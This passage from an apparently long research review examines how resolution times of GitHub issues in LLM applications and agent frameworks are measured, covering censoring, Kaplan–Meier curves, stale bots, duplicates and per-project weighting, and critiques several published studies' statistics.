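| Waiting for attention | A maintainer replies | 12 | 0 |
| Diagnosis | The maintainer reproduces the crash | 5 | 2 |
| Repair | The maintainer submits a pull request | 1 | 1 |
| Review | Another developer merges it | 4 | 0.5 |
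| Administrative closing | Somebody closes the issue | 7 | 0 |
| Total | | 29 | 3.5 |

Diagnosis consists mostly of waiting for the user to send the reply that the program could not parse. The issue stays open for the final week because the pull request lacked the keyword that closes an issue automatically. Even if the repair had taken eight hours instead of one, the issue could have closed on the same date.

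Researchers can time some of these phases separately. *A Methodology for Analyzing Uptake of Software Technologies Among Developers* (2019) measures only the wait for a first reply and includes issues that never received one. The wait for a first response and the total time can also change independently. *Understanding the Helpfulness of Stale Bot for Pull-based Development* (Khatoonabadi, Costa and colleagues, 2023) covers pull requests in 20 large projects from a year before to a year after each project adopted a bot that closes inactive ones. After adoption, merged pull requests got their first review about 21% sooner than the earlier trend predicted, but their total resolution time did not change significantly.

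An issue can stay open long after developers have fixed the problem it describes. Next.js, a framework for building websites, had 2,244 open issues on 10 August 2026, when its maintainers began working through them with the help of an AI agent. The project had closed 1,462 of them by 4 September, according to *How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month* (Hernanz, 2026). Of these, 543 (37%) described problems that developers had already fixed, so the closing date shows when somebody checked the report, which may have been long after the repair. Another 237 (16%) described expected behaviour, so there was nothing to repair.

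### Closer measures of effort

The size of a fix, in changed lines or files, is a closer measure of the amount of work than elapsed time. Banyongrakkul and colleagues cite a study by Lai and others in which machine-learning issues took longer to resolve than other issues in the same kind of project, but the fixes did not differ significantly in size. The extra time may have gone into waiting or diagnosis. Fix size can't separate the two, since a developer may spend a week finding the one line to change.

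The number of comments and people involved can capture some of the work of diagnosis and review. Khatoonabadi and colleagues counted both for pull requests, excluding the bot, and also counted the changes made after submission, which show how much reworking a proposal needed. But a widespread bug may attract 50 comments from people who are only reporting that they have the same problem.

Logged working time would be the most direct measure, but it is seldom available. The record GitHub returns for an issue includes the number of comments and the assignees, but not the hours worked. Agents' sessions are easier to time. The Next.js agent spent an average of 30 minutes investigating whether an issue could be closed, but this was machine time and did not include any repair.

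### Issues that are still open

An open issue has no closing time, so researchers know only that it lasted at least until the day they collected the data. This is called censoring. Leaving out open issues can reverse a comparison of how long issues take to close.

Suppose a project receives 100 issues of type A and 100 of type B, and researchers follow each for 100 days.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---:|---:|
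| Closed by day 100 | 90 | 40 |
| Still open at day 100 | 10 | 60 |
| Median time among closed issues | 5 days | 2 days |
| Median time among all issues | Somewhat over 5 days | More than 100 days |

When open issues are counted too, type A has the shorter median time to close. Its fiftieth issue closes a little after day 5, by which time 45 have closed. Only 20 of the 100 type B issues have closed by day 2, and fewer than 50 have closed by day 100. Type B looks faster by the median among closed issues because that median leaves out the issues that are still open.

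A survival curve gives the probability, S(t), that an issue is still open t days after it was opened. The curve starts at 1 and falls as issues close. The median time to close is when it reaches 0.5. The curve for type B is still at 0.6 on day 100.

Real issues open on different dates, so researchers can follow some for years and others for only a few days. The Kaplan–Meier method allows for this. At each time when an issue closes, it multiplies the current value of the curve by:

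1 − (issues that close at that time / issues still open and under observation just before it)

Suppose three of a tracker's five issues closed after 2, 6 and 10 days, and the other two are still open after 4 and 30 days. At day 2, one of five closes, so the curve falls to 0.8. The issue open for 4 days leaves the calculation after day 4 because nobody knows what will happen to it next. At day 6, one of the remaining three closes, giving 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.53. At day 10, one of two closes, giving 0.27. This is the first value below 0.5, so the median is 10 days, compared with 6 days for the three closed issues alone.

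The method assumes that issues leaving observation would have closed at the same rate as those that remain. This assumption is usually reasonable when issues leave only because data collection ended.

Studies that use only closed issues also make new kinds of problems look quick to resolve. If people started reporting an agent failure three months before the data was collected, every closed report of it must have been closed within three months.

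Neither Wang and colleagues nor Banyongrakkul and colleagues include open issues in their comparisons of resolution time. Wang and colleagues collected open and closed issues and modeled topics in 51,134 of them, but they describe their time analysis as covering "over 30,000 resolved issues". If the exact number is close to 30,000, about 40% of the modeled issues had no resolution time.

### An example from licensing discussions

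In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide real data with the same problem. They read 337 GitHub issues about software licences, 171 discussions on Hugging Face's pages for LLMs and 84 on its pages for datasets.

| | GitHub projects | LLMs | Datasets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Median time, closed only | 0.1 days | 0.5 days | 2.4 days |
| Mean time, closed only | 14.3 days | 12.1 days | 24.1 days |
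| Closed within 1 day | 204 (61%) | 51 (30%) | 23 (27%) |
| Closed within 30 days | 274 (81%) | 79 (46%) | 40 (48%) |
| Closed within 90 days | 288 (85%) | 83 (49%) | 43 (51%) |
| Closed within 180 days | 292 (87%) | 85 (50%) | 49 (58%) |
| Still open | 39 (12%) | 85 (50%) | 34 (40%) |

The median time to close for closed LLM discussions is half a day, but 86 of all 171 LLM discussions had not closed within 180 days. Licensing questions about LLMs appear to close about five times as fast as those about datasets when only closed discussions are counted, but the dataset discussions are faster when all discussions are included. The share of dataset discussions that had closed reached half between day 30 and day 90, while the share of LLM discussions reached half only after day 180. The mean also misleadingly makes the LLM discussions look slightly faster than the GitHub issues, although a much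 larger share of the GitHub issues had closed.

The data don't show convincingly that dataset questions are resolved faster than LLM questions. The share closed is almost the same for both throughout the first 90 days, and the LLM median depends on one or two discussions. The gap between GitHub and Hugging Face is much larger.

Wang, Chen and colleagues report the open discussions and conclude correctly that discussions on Hugging Face were slower to close. They also write that half of the LLM issues remained unresolved after two years, but their table can't establish this. A discussion that began a month before the data collection and hadn't closed counts as open, although it was followed for only a month. A Kaplan–Meier curve would account for this and might give a shorter median time to closing for LLMs.

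### Bots that close inactive issues

When a stale bot closes inactive issues, the measured resolution time can reflect the bot's settings instead of how long fixes take. Suppose developers fix 40 of 100 issues within 60 days, a bot closes 30 inactive ones on day 67, and 30 stay open. Counting every closing as a resolution gives a median of 67 days across all 100 issues, which is the bot's default waiting period. But developers have fixed fewer than half of the issues, so the median time to fix is not yet known.

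It is safer to report the share of all issues fixed by a given day, counting abandoned issues as unfixed, than to treat the bot's closings as censored. With censoring, the Kaplan–Meier estimate would be valid only if developers would have fixed the abandoned issues as often as the ones people were still discussing.

Bots also treat some kinds of issue differently. In *Should I Stale or Should I Close?*, Wessel, Steinmacher and colleagues examined the settings of an earlier stale bot in 765 projects. Their table shows that bugs were exempt in 67.6% of projects with settings specifically for issues, but in only 17.6% of the larger group that used the same settings for issues and pull requests. Together that is about 210 of 746 projects, or 28%, which doesn't support their conclusion that bug reports are generally exempt. Where bugs were exempt, the bot could close neglected questions while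 neglected bugs stayed open, which would make questions look faster to resolve.

The settings can also change over time. SaltStack, a project that Wessel and colleagues describe, changed its waiting period 59 times between May and December 2017, shortening it gradually so that maintainers would not have too many stale issues to inspect at once. By December 2018 the bot had closed more than 3,500 issues. A researcher could easily mistake the shorter waits for faster work by developers.

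Claude Code's tracker relies heavily on automatic closing. A script from Anthropic sets the delay at 3 days after the label "invalid", 7 days after a request for more information or steps to reproduce the problem, and 14 days after the label "stale". *Claude Code's Issue Tracker at Scale* (azkore, 2026) estimated that bots had made between 49% and 71% of the tracker's 26,792 closings by 14 March 2026. Claude wrote this analysis at a user's request, and the estimate is based on labels rather than on which account closed each issue. Even if the lower figure is right, the typical time to closing in this tracker would be a poor measure of how long repairs take.

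### Duplicates and reopened issues

The same analysis describes a bug that made Claude Code lose the names users had given to their sessions. Users first reported it on 8 January 2026 and, according to azkore, still had it on 14 March, 65 days later. Four of the 12 related issues had been closed as duplicates, including the first report. A study that counted every closing as a resolution would record four resolutions of a bug that users still had. Because the tracker locks closed issues after seven days, a user who still has the problem must open a new issue, and the time to closing is then measured from the new issue's opening date.

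Duplicates can also make measured resolution times too long. In the Next.js clean-up, 278 of the 1,462 closed issues (19%) were duplicates, and some may have stayed open for years before somebody noticed the duplication. Researchers can avoid both errors by linking each duplicate to the original report and measuring from the first report to the fix.

A reopened issue has several possible resolution times. If an issue closes on day 3, reopens on day 60 and closes again on day 70, it took 3 days to the first closing and 70 days to the last, and was open for 13 days in total. GitHub's issue record has only one field for the closing time, so researchers need the event log to calculate the other times. The time to the last closing is probably the best measure for a bug that the first fix did not resolve.

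A low reopening rate is only weak evidence that issues were closed correctly. Hernanz reports that 3 of the 1,462 Next.js issues were reopened, but some had been closed for less than two weeks, and users who had switched to other software had little reason to object.

### Pull requests and very old issues

GitHub's API returns issues and pull requests together, so failing to filter out the pull requests can change resolution times as well as counts. Developers often merge pull requests quickly. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) found that 42,957 merged pull requests in Galaxy, a platform for scientific data analysis, closed in a median of 0.30 days, or about seven hours. Suppose 20 of 100 issues and 80 of 100 pull requests close within a day. Half of the combined set then closes within a day, even though the median for the issues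 alone could be several weeks.

Wang and colleagues do not mention removing pull requests when they describe how they collected issues. If pull requests remained in the data, they could be another reason the bug topic on code contributions and reviews is large.

The mean time to merge in Galaxy was 9.51 days, more than 30 times the median. Most pull requests took hours, but a few took long enough to raise the mean. In the study by Banyongrakkul and colleagues, the slowest of 401 issues about pre-trained models took 1,260 days. That issue alone accounts for 3.1 days (1,260 / 401) of the 40-day mean.

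The choice between mean and median can change which topics look slowest. Among the core functionality topics of Wang and colleagues, none of the three with the highest medians is among the three with the highest means. They prioritize the median in their method section, but the times in their introduction, including 654.8 hours for prompt templates, match the ranking by mean. A reader could easily mistake that figure for the time a typical issue needs.

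The mean is still useful for estimating a backlog, which can't be calculated from the median. If 36 new issues arrive each week, as they do in Next.js, and stay open for an average of 10 weeks, the project will have about 360 open issues at a time.

### Differences between projects

Some projects close everything faster than others, perhaps because they have paid staff or a bot that quickly closes inactive items. Khatoonabadi and colleagues found that one such bot, Stale bot, closed between 0% and 37.3% of open pull requests in an average month, depending on the project. Its activity was related to the waiting period maintainers had set, but not significantly to the size of the backlog.

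Such differences between projects can look like differences between kinds of issue. Suppose one project closes every issue in 1 day and another closes every issue in 30 days. If 90 of 100 installation issues come from the fast project and 90 of 100 prompt issues come from the slow one, the median time to close is 1 day for installation issues and 30 days for prompt issues, even though both kinds take the same time within each project.

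Wang and colleagues combined issues from 669 repositories without adjusting for differences between projects. Banyongrakkul and colleagues took equal numbers of closed issues about pre-trained models and about other matters from each of 27 projects, and checked that the two groups had similar proportions of bugs, questions and requests. Differences between projects are therefore much less likely to distort their comparison, but it too leaves out issues that are still open.

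Another approach is to include the project in a statistical model. Khatoonabadi and colleagues gave each project its own baseline, so that a project that had always been slow would not distort the estimated effect of the bot.

### Steps in a sound comparison

*Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026), a study of the nf-core community's data pipelines, is a useful model. It analyses issues and pull requests separately, treats open ones as censored, and uses both Kaplan–Meier curves and a Cox model, which estimates how much a feature raises or lowers the rate at which open issues close, after allowing for other features. The study sensibly treats its results as associations. In Galaxy, for example, issues with an assigned developer closed faster, but maintainers may assign developers mainly to issues they already intend to fix.

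For LLM applications, a comparison of two kinds of issue could follow these steps:

1. Choose the event to time, such as the first reply, the merged fix or the closing. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026), for example, times security flaws from the code change that introduced them to the change that fixed them, which avoids relying on when somebody closed a report.
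2. Remove pull requests, or analyse them separately.
3. Keep the open issues, and record how long each had been open when data collection ended.
4. Use the event log to separate fixes from closings by bots and closings without a repair. Link duplicates to the original report, and apply one rule to all reopened issues.
5. Compare the two kinds of issue within the same projects and over the same period, by matching them or by including project and opening date in the model.
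6. Report survival curves and the shares resolved after fixed periods, such as 7, 30 and 90 days. Give the median where the curve reaches it, with a range for sampling error.
7. To compare effort, add the size of the fix, the number of people involved and, where a project records them, the hours worked.

The fourth step will probably take the most work. Researchers can automate part of it by checking which account closed an issue and whether a merged pull request is linked to it, but neither check is conclusive, so somebody still has to read a sample of the issues.

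## Which kinds of issue stay open longest

Four studies report relevant closing times, but none follows all seven steps. Wang and colleagues ranked topics within bug reports and core functionality issues. Banyongrakkul and colleagues compared issues about pre-trained models with other issues, and Liu and colleagues compared agent frameworks. The earlier *Comparative analysis of real issues in open-source machine learning projects* (Lai, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) compared machine-learning issues with other issues in projects that mostly predate LLM applications. All four studies timed only closed issues, so censoring could distort every result.

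| Study | Population | Statistic | Result, slowest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Core functionality issues | Median hours (order only) | Training with pre-trained models (2,654 issues); model loading (863); quantization (392) |
| Wang and colleagues | Core functionality issues | Mean hours | Code contribution and review, 934.2 (645 issues); similarity search, 787.5 (657); prompt templates, 654.8 (783) |
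| Wang and colleagues | Bug reports | Median hours (order only) | Environment set-up (367 issues); chat models and scripts (483); batch size and training configuration (1,508) |
| Wang and colleagues | Bug reports | Mean hours (order only) | Chat models and scripts (483 issues); OpenAI embedding and attribute errors (683); PDF and file loading (547) |
| Banyongrakkul and colleagues | 401 model-related and 401 other issues, 27 projects | Mean days | Model-related, 40; other, 26 |
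| Banyongrakkul and colleagues | Model-related issues by theme | Mean days | Performance and output quality, 79; requests for enhancements, 48; hardware shortest of seven |
| Lai and colleagues | 147 machine-learning and 147 other issues with merged fixes, 27 projects | Median days | Machine learning, 25; other, 11 |
| Lai and colleagues | The same 294 issues | Mean days | Machine learning, 101; other, 61 |
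| Lai and colleagues | The 147 machine-learning issues by category | Median days | Data, 38; miscellaneous, 35; training process, 20; model, 15; third-party software, 11; GPU, 2 |
| Lai and colleagues | The 147 machine-learning issues by category | Mean days | Data, 143; model, 121; miscellaneous, 90; training process, 78; third-party software, 70; GPU, 2 |
| Liu and colleagues | Closed issues in 8 agent frameworks | Median days | Semantic Kernel and Haystack, over 10; LlamaIndex, about 1 |

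The three means in the second row are 38.9, 32.8 and 27.3 days. The issue counts for Wang and colleagues cover every issue in each topic, including some that were still open and so had no closing time.

### Two rankings in one study

The abstract of the paper by Wang and colleagues lists code review, similarity search and prompt template design as the most time-consuming topics. (Similarity search finds stored texts that are close in meaning to a query, usually to supply passages for a prompt.) This ranking covers only topics within core functionality and uses the mean, although the researchers' main measure is the median. Neither the abstract nor the introduction mentions either point.

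Among core functionality topics, training with pre-trained models, model loading and quantization stay open longest by median. Among bug reports, "chat models and scripts" is the only topic in the top three by both median and mean. Environment set-up, which covers problems such as mismatched versions of CUDA and PyTorch, has the longest median time but is not in the top three by mean.

The text gives exact hours only for the three means. It describes the order of the medians, which are shown as bars in two charts. Wang's master's thesis, which has the same title as the paper by Wang and colleagues, lists the same three topics in its abstract, again without identifying the statistic.

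A topic can have a high mean time to close and an ordinary median if a few of its issues stay open for years. Suppose all 783 prompt template issues had closed, with a mean time of 654.8 hours. If 20 of them had taken two years each (17,520 hours), those 20 would account for 350,400 of the topic's 512,708 hours. The other 763 would average 213 hours, or about nine days.

Closed issues about training, loading or quantization had a longer median time to close than those about prompt templates. But code review, similarity search and prompt templates had the highest mean times, probably because some of their issues stayed open for a very long time. Both rankings measure calendar time, so they don't show which topic required the most work.

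Wang and colleagues call collaboration, retrieval and prompt design "major bottlenecks" in their introduction, but in the results section they conclude that model-related engineering dominates the slowest core functionality issues and recommend better tools for training, loading and optimizing models. These conclusions would lead a team that can fund only one new tool to different choices.

Chance may also partly explain the order of the three means. In the machine-learning issues Lai and colleagues studied, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) was about 1.75 times the mean. If closing times in these topics had the same spread relative to their means, the standard error, or typical chance error in the mean, would be about 64 hours for code review, 54 for similarity search and 41 for prompt templates. The gaps between neighbouring topics are 147 and 133 hours, and neither is more than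 about two standard errors of the difference. The 279-hour gap between code review and prompt templates would be much harder to explain by chance.

The bug reports give another reason to be cautious about code review. It is the largest topic among them, but it isn't one of the three slowest by either statistic. If reviewing code for LLM applications were unusually slow, the topic would probably be slow in both collections. The core functionality issues on code review may include planned features that waited a long time for a contributor, or pull requests that nobody finished.

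### Are issues about models slower than other issues?

Banyongrakkul and colleagues compared how long model-related and other issues stayed open, using random samples of closed issues matched by project. If a project had too few other issues, they used fewer of its model-related ones to match, and they dropped projects that had no closed issues in one of the groups. This left 401 of the 840 model-related issues, from 27 of the 31 projects.

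The researchers used seBERT, a language model trained on software-engineering text, to sort the 802 issues into bugs, questions and enhancements. They checked 260 of these by hand and agreed with seBERT on 249 (95.8%). The mix of issue types did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.2).

The model-related issues took a mean of 40 days to close, compared with 26 for the others. The slowest model-related issue took 1,260 days, and the slowest of the others took 507. Removing those two issues would narrow the gap only from 14 days to about 12, so they don't explain most of it.

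Banyongrakkul and colleagues tested the difference with the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all the closing times together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The test uses only the order of the times, so an issue that took 1,260 days counts no more than it would if it had come last by a single day. The result was p = 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

However, they used a one-sided test, which checks only whether model-related issues took longer. A two-sided test, which also allows for the opposite result, would give a p-value of roughly 0.09. Using a one-sided test is defensible because Lai and colleagues had already found a difference in this direction, but the result is statistically significant only under that test.

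The difference between the groups is also small. With 401 issues in each, a p-value of 0.047 implies that a randomly chosen model-related issue took longer than a randomly chosen other issue about 53% of the time, counting ties as half. With no difference, it would be 50%.

Lai and colleagues found a clearer difference in a smaller and more tightly filtered sample. They started from 4,524 AI projects and kept 428 that were written in Python, recent, popular and active. These had 40,933 issues, of which 3,133 were closed and had a merged pull request that mentioned them. From these, the researchers kept the 151 issues that had at least one of 280 machine-learning terms in the title and a fix involving code that used TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch, three libraries for building models. They dropped four because their projects had no suitable issue for comparison, and matched the remaining 147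 with 147 other issues from the same projects.

The median was 25 days for machine-learning issues and 11 days for the others (p = 0.01). The test statistic, U, shows how often the machine-learning issue was the slower of a pair:

U / (number of possible pairs) = 12,653.5 / (147 × 147) = 0.586

The machine-learning issue took longer to close in 58.6% of pairs, again counting ties as half. Lai and colleagues call this a small effect, but machine-learning issues were slower throughout the distribution. A quarter of them closed within 5 days and three-quarters within 105, compared with 2 and 56 days for the other issues.

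This sample includes only issues with a merged fix, so closings by bots and abandoned reports are much less of a problem than in the other studies, and the times are closer to how long developers took to produce a repair. The requirement also makes the sample narrow, since fewer than 8% of the 40,933 issues met it.

The fixes were about the same size, with medians of 88 changed lines for machine-learning issues and 80 for the others (p = 0.46). Lai and colleagues suggest that the extra time may go into retraining models, locating the fault or asking reporters for missing details, but they did not measure any of these.

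They read the issues that took more than 200 days, 23 related to machine learning and 14 unrelated. Some were improvements that nobody urgently needed, some involved restructuring code or removing unnecessary dependencies, and others required several pull requests. Low priority therefore explains at least part of the long tail that raises the means (101 and 61 days). The same may be true of the slowest topics in the study by Wang and colleagues.

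Lai and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Sun and others examined 329 issues from three machine-learning projects and found that developers fixed nearly 70% of the bugs within a month. This older study is less useful for this comparison because it had no comparison group, so it can't show whether a month is slow.

Both matched studies found that model-related issues took longer to resolve than other issues in the same projects, so a modest difference is probably real, at least among closed issues. The difference is too small to help much in predicting how long any one issue will take.

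### Output quality, training and requests

Banyongrakkul and colleagues also compared closing times across their seven themes of model-related issues and found significant differences (p < 0.001). Issues with performance and output quality took longest to close, with a mean of 79 days, possibly because bad output is especially hard to fix.

Most of the delay seems to come from somewhere else. The theme has three parts: poor output (106 challenges), training and evaluation (43) and processing time (23). Training and evaluation had a mean of 202 days. If the timed issues had the same proportions as the full collection, the mean for the other two parts would be:

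(172 × 79 − 43 × 202) / 129 = 38 days

That is close to the 40-day mean for all model-related issues. By this estimate, complaints about poor output and slow processing took about as long as other model-related issues.

The 202-day figure is uncertain. The timing analysis covered fewer than half of the 840 issues, so the figure probably depends on only about 20 cases. If the issue that took 1,260 days was one of them, it would account for about 60 of the 202 days.

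The training and evaluation category also mixes faults, such as incompatible data formats, wrongly aligned labels and missing validation data, with requests for better charts and more accurate models. The slowest to resolve were issues that required retraining or fine-tuning a model to improve its accuracy. A developer may be able to correct a wrong label in minutes, but retraining requires data, computing time and an evaluation of the new model, which may turn out to be no better than the old one.

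Enhancement requests, the second-slowest theme, took a mean of 48 days to close. Developers considered each proposal's difficulty and cost, whether it belonged in the project and whether people might misuse it, and they rejected several. For example, they rejected a user's request to make BabyAGI, an early agent program, work with SingularGPT, a tool that automates user interfaces from written instructions. The closing time of a rejected request measures how long developers took to reject it, so it isn't a repair time.

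Closing times can vary considerably with the type of work. Lai and colleagues cite a study by Murgia and others of 14,000 issue reports from 34 projects, in which resolution time depended on whether the work was a correction, an adaptation, an improvement or a preventive change. Banyongrakkul and colleagues balanced bugs, questions and enhancements between their two main groups, but not between the seven themes, so the themes may differ in their mix of work. They may also differ in their mix of projects, since one project supplied 239 of the 840 model-related issues (28%).

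In the study by Lai and colleagues, issues about the training process took a median of 20 days and a mean of 78, both below the figures for machine-learning issues as a whole. Data issues took longest by both measures. Model issues ranked second by mean (121 days) but fourth by median (15 days). These rankings are not strong evidence, because the differences between categories were not significant (p = 0.47) and the GPU category contained only two issues.

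The studies may disagree about training because they filtered issues differently. Lai and colleagues required a merged code change. They point out that retraining a model can solve a problem without changing the code, so their sample would miss many of the retraining requests that were so slow in the other study. They also moved problems with training data into the data category. Wang and colleagues applied neither rule, and training with pre-trained models was their slowest core functionality topic by median. Obtaining a better model may therefore be the slow part of training, and ordinary bugs in training code may take no longer to fix than other bugs.

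### Differences between agent frameworks

Liu and colleagues reported closing times by framework rather than by type of issue, and the times varied widely. The median was shortest in LlamaIndex, which connects LLMs to external data, at about 1 day, and longest in Semantic Kernel (Microsoft's framework) and Haystack, at more than 10 days. That is roughly a tenfold difference, whereas the medians Lai and colleagues found for two kinds of issue within the same projects, 25 and 11 days, differ by a factor of about 2.3. In all eight frameworks the mean was higher than the median, so each had some issues that took much longer than usual.

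The kinds of issue being closed may differ between frameworks. In LlamaIndex, 770 of the 800 closed issues in the collection (96%) had a linked pull request. The share was also high in AutoGen (95%) and Letta (91%), which, like LlamaIndex, had low median closing times, but it was only 36% in Haystack and 27% in Semantic Kernel. The slower projects' closed issues probably include more questions, abandoned reports and fixes that nobody linked. Liu and colleagues used different subsets for different analyses and do not specify which one applies to closing times, so it is unclear how much this affects the medians.

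These differences would make a combined ranking of topics hard to interpret. Semantic Kernel and Haystack account for 8,107 of the 10,813 closed issues (75%). Planning is one of the largest topics among the agent issues, and its typical words include "stepwiseplanner" and "actionplanner", the names of Semantic Kernel components. A closing time for that topic would largely reflect how quickly Semantic Kernel closes issues, and planning might look slow for that reason alone.

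The ranking by Wang and colleagues could have the same problem, especially in a small topic such as quantization (392 core functionality issues), where one slow project could account for a large share of the issues.

### Closing times for the main kinds of failure

Loading and memory failures have the most timing evidence, and it is mixed. Model loading was the second-slowest core functionality topic by median, and environment set-up was the slowest among bug reports. But CUDA memory errors and PyTorch model loading, two of the largest bug topics, were not among the three slowest by either statistic. Hardware problems, including memory errors, closed faster than any other theme in the study by Banyongrakkul and colleagues.

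These results could all be correct. A memory error may close quickly once a maintainer explains that the model is too large for the user's GPU, while a version conflict may require several rounds of testing on a machine the maintainer doesn't have. The core functionality topic on loading includes work on wrappers (code that gives different models a common interface), and some of that work probably adds new features. None of the studies reports separate closing times for failed installations, damaged checkpoints or memory errors while loading.

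There is no usable closing time for context-length overruns. Wang and colleagues' tokenization topic was not among their three slowest bug topics, but it also covers other tokenizer faults. Their topic on PDF and file loading had the third-longest mean closing time among bug reports. The ranking does not separate long PDFs that fill the context window from short ones that a program can fail to open. Liu and colleagues group prompts and token management in a single topic and report no closing times for it.

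The only figure for prompts is a mean of 654.8 hours (27.3 days) for prompt templates. It comes from core functionality issues, so it probably includes requests for new template features as well as prompts that had stopped working. Wang and colleagues attribute the long times to the trial and error of writing prompts. That is plausible, but if it were the reason, a typical prompt issue should be slow too, and prompt templates are not among the three slowest topics by median. A few neglected requests could also produce a mean this high.

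There is no separate figure for how long issues about replies that a program can't parse stay open. Banyongrakkul and colleagues put failed JSON conversions and badly formatted prompts under model usage, a theme whose issues closed faster than those in most others. But that theme also covers mismatched tensors, rejected passwords or keys, and faults in graphical interfaces, so its closing time is weak evidence of how quickly parsing issues close.

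None of the four studies gives a closing time for hallucinations as a separate kind of issue. The nearest figure is the 79-day mean for performance and output quality issues, which also include distorted images, slow processing and model training. Without training, the mean is an estimated 38 days, but that still covers much more than false statements. Disagreement over whether to fix the harness or the model could keep reports of false statements open longer, while a maintainer who considers false statements a limitation of the model could close the reports the same day.

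## How far the findings hold beyond the repositories studied

Closing times differ tenfold between agent frameworks, so measured times can depend heavily on which projects researchers choose, as can failure counts. Developers of other applications need to know which findings would probably hold for theirs.

### A few projects supply most of the reports

Qwen models account for 449 of the 705 failures that Yu and colleagues studied (63.7%), but only 2,249 of the 5,302 initial issues (42.4%). After filtering, they kept one in five Qwen issues, about one in nine Llama issues and one in 17 DeepSeek issues. They attribute the uneven counts to community size, release dates and popularity. If stars measure popularity, it can't be the main reason, because DeepSeek's repositories had 223,200 stars and Qwen's had 45,700. DeepSeek's trackers may have attracted more general questions, which the researchers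 excluded.

The imbalance has little effect on the study's main finding. Environment and user configuration faults together caused 71% of the 705 failures. Giving the three model series equal weight lowers this to 68%, because DeepSeek had a smaller share of these faults (58%).

Claude Code supplies 2,343 of the 3,864 bugs in the study of coding tools by Zhang and colleagues (60.6%), Codex supplies 1,192 and Gemini CLI only 329. The combined percentages therefore mostly describe Claude Code. Averaging the three tools' own percentages gives each tool equal weight. For bugs that the researchers attributed to model behaviour, the result is:

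(159/2,343 + 43/329 + 183/1,192) / 3 = (6.79% + 13.07% + 15.35%) / 3 = 11.7%

The published figure is 10.0%. The table repeats the calculation for the five largest causes.

| Cause | Claude Code | Gemini CLI | Codex | All bugs combined | Tools weighted equally |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| API and integration errors | 21.1% | 14.9% | 23.7% | 21.4% | 19.9% |
| Configuration and setup | 18.7% | 12.5% | 11.3% | 15.9% | 14.1% |
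| User interaction and interface | 9.9% | 18.5% | 11.5% | 11.1% | 13.3% |
| Environment and platform | 9.9% | 13.1% | 10.9% | 10.5% | 11.3% |
| Model behaviour | 6.8% | 13.1% | 15.4% | 10.0% | 11.7% |

API, integration and configuration errors together fall from 37.2% to 34.0%. They outnumber model-behaviour bugs in each of the three tools, so they would still outnumber them however the tools were weighted. The ranking of individual causes varies much more between tools. Model behaviour is the second-largest of the ten causes in Codex but the eighth-largest in Claude Code, and the user interface is the leading cause in Gemini CLI.

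Weighting the three tools equally is not automatically better than combining their reports. The combined figure describes a report picked at random from the three trackers, and the equally weighted figure describes a tool picked at random. Neither describes a typical user, because that would require knowing how many people use each tool. Equal weighting also gives a lot of influence to Gemini CLI's 329 bugs. From sampling error alone, Gemini CLI's share of model-behaviour bugs could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 17%.

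Reweighting makes more difference to the agent-reactive bugs that Chen and colleagues collected from two coding tools and two frameworks.

| Trigger | Share of all 255 bugs | Share with the four projects weighted equally |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ignored instructions | 26.3% | 21.9% |
| Unexpected tool arguments | 24.3% | 23.6% |
| Message template conflict | 19.2% | 26.3% |

The order of the three triggers reverses, because the coding tools supply two-thirds of the bugs but few of the template conflicts. The gaps are small enough that chance could also change the order, so the most common trigger in these repositories may not be the most common elsewhere.

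One project accounts for 239 of the 840 model-related issues (28.5%) that Banyongrakkul and colleagues read, while the other 30 average 20 each. Five of the study's seven themes each contain between 106 and 118 of the 915 challenges. A dozen more hardware problems or a dozen fewer requests in a project that large could easily change the order of those five themes.

### Missing projects and users

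Banyongrakkul and colleagues started from a public dataset of GitHub projects that reuse pre-trained models and report how many projects remained after each filter.

| Filter | Projects left | Issues left |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original dataset | 28,575 | Not stated |
| Uses a model with more than 2,000 downloads | 5,938 | 197,882 |
| Meets thresholds for size, popularity and activity | 293 | 116,658 |
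| Written in Python | 253 | 101,596 |
| Mostly in English | 227 | 93,061 |
| Is an application, not a model or a tool for AI developers | 37 | 8,671 |
| Has at least one model-related issue | 31 | 8,373 |

About one project in 900 remained after all the filtering. The thresholds for size, popularity and activity removed 95% of the projects that reached that step but only 41% of their issues, because busy projects have most of the issues. The results may therefore represent reported problems reasonably well but provide little information about the typical project, which is small and has few users. The Python and English filters removed relatively few projects. The last manual review removed far more issues than either filter, and also removed the model repositories and developer tools that several other studies rely on.

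Wang and colleagues' filters also favoured active, documented projects in English. Yu and colleagues considered only models with an official, active GitHub repository and gave priority to those with at least 500 stars. They left out Mistral's main repository because it had fewer than 30 closed issues. Mistral's users may well have had similar failures and reported them elsewhere.

The people who report issues are also unusual in that most of them write software or at least use a command line. Wang and colleagues collected descriptions of more than 100,000 applications published on GPTStore, Poe, Ora and Hugging Face, and sorted about 25,000 of them by purpose. Education was the largest category at 17.7%, followed by image generation at 13.8% and entertainment at 12.7%. Technology and programming made up only 6.1%. The study's failure data came from GitHub, so it does not cover how these applications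 fail, such as when a teacher's homework assistant gives a wrong answer.

The biggest gap in the evidence is private company systems, such as a bank's internal search tool or an insurer's claims assistant. Their users report problems to a help desk, and companies rarely publish those records. A company that gives its staff identical computers would probably have fewer library conflicts than an open-source project whose users install it on their own machines. It might have more trouble with access permissions and old databases, but neither guess can be confirmed from public issue trackers.

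### Do integration and environment faults outnumber model faults everywhere?

Most of the studies that allow a comparison attribute more failures to the software around the model than to the model itself. The studies use different categories and denominators, so percentages in different rows can't be compared directly.

| Study | Denominator | Integration, environment and configuration | Model |
|---|---|---:|---:|
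| Zhang and colleagues | 3,864 bugs in coding tools | 1,843 (47.7%) | 385 (10.0%) |
| Banyongrakkul and colleagues | 915 challenges | 344 (37.6%) | 106 (11.6%), poor output only |
| Islam and colleagues, Stack Overflow | 951 posts | 37% | 6% |
| Islam and colleagues, GitHub | About 215 bugs | 33% | 2% |
| Cai and colleagues | 559 identified causes | 99 (17.7%) | 104 (18.6%) |
| Yu and colleagues | 705 failures | 501 (71.1%) | No such category |

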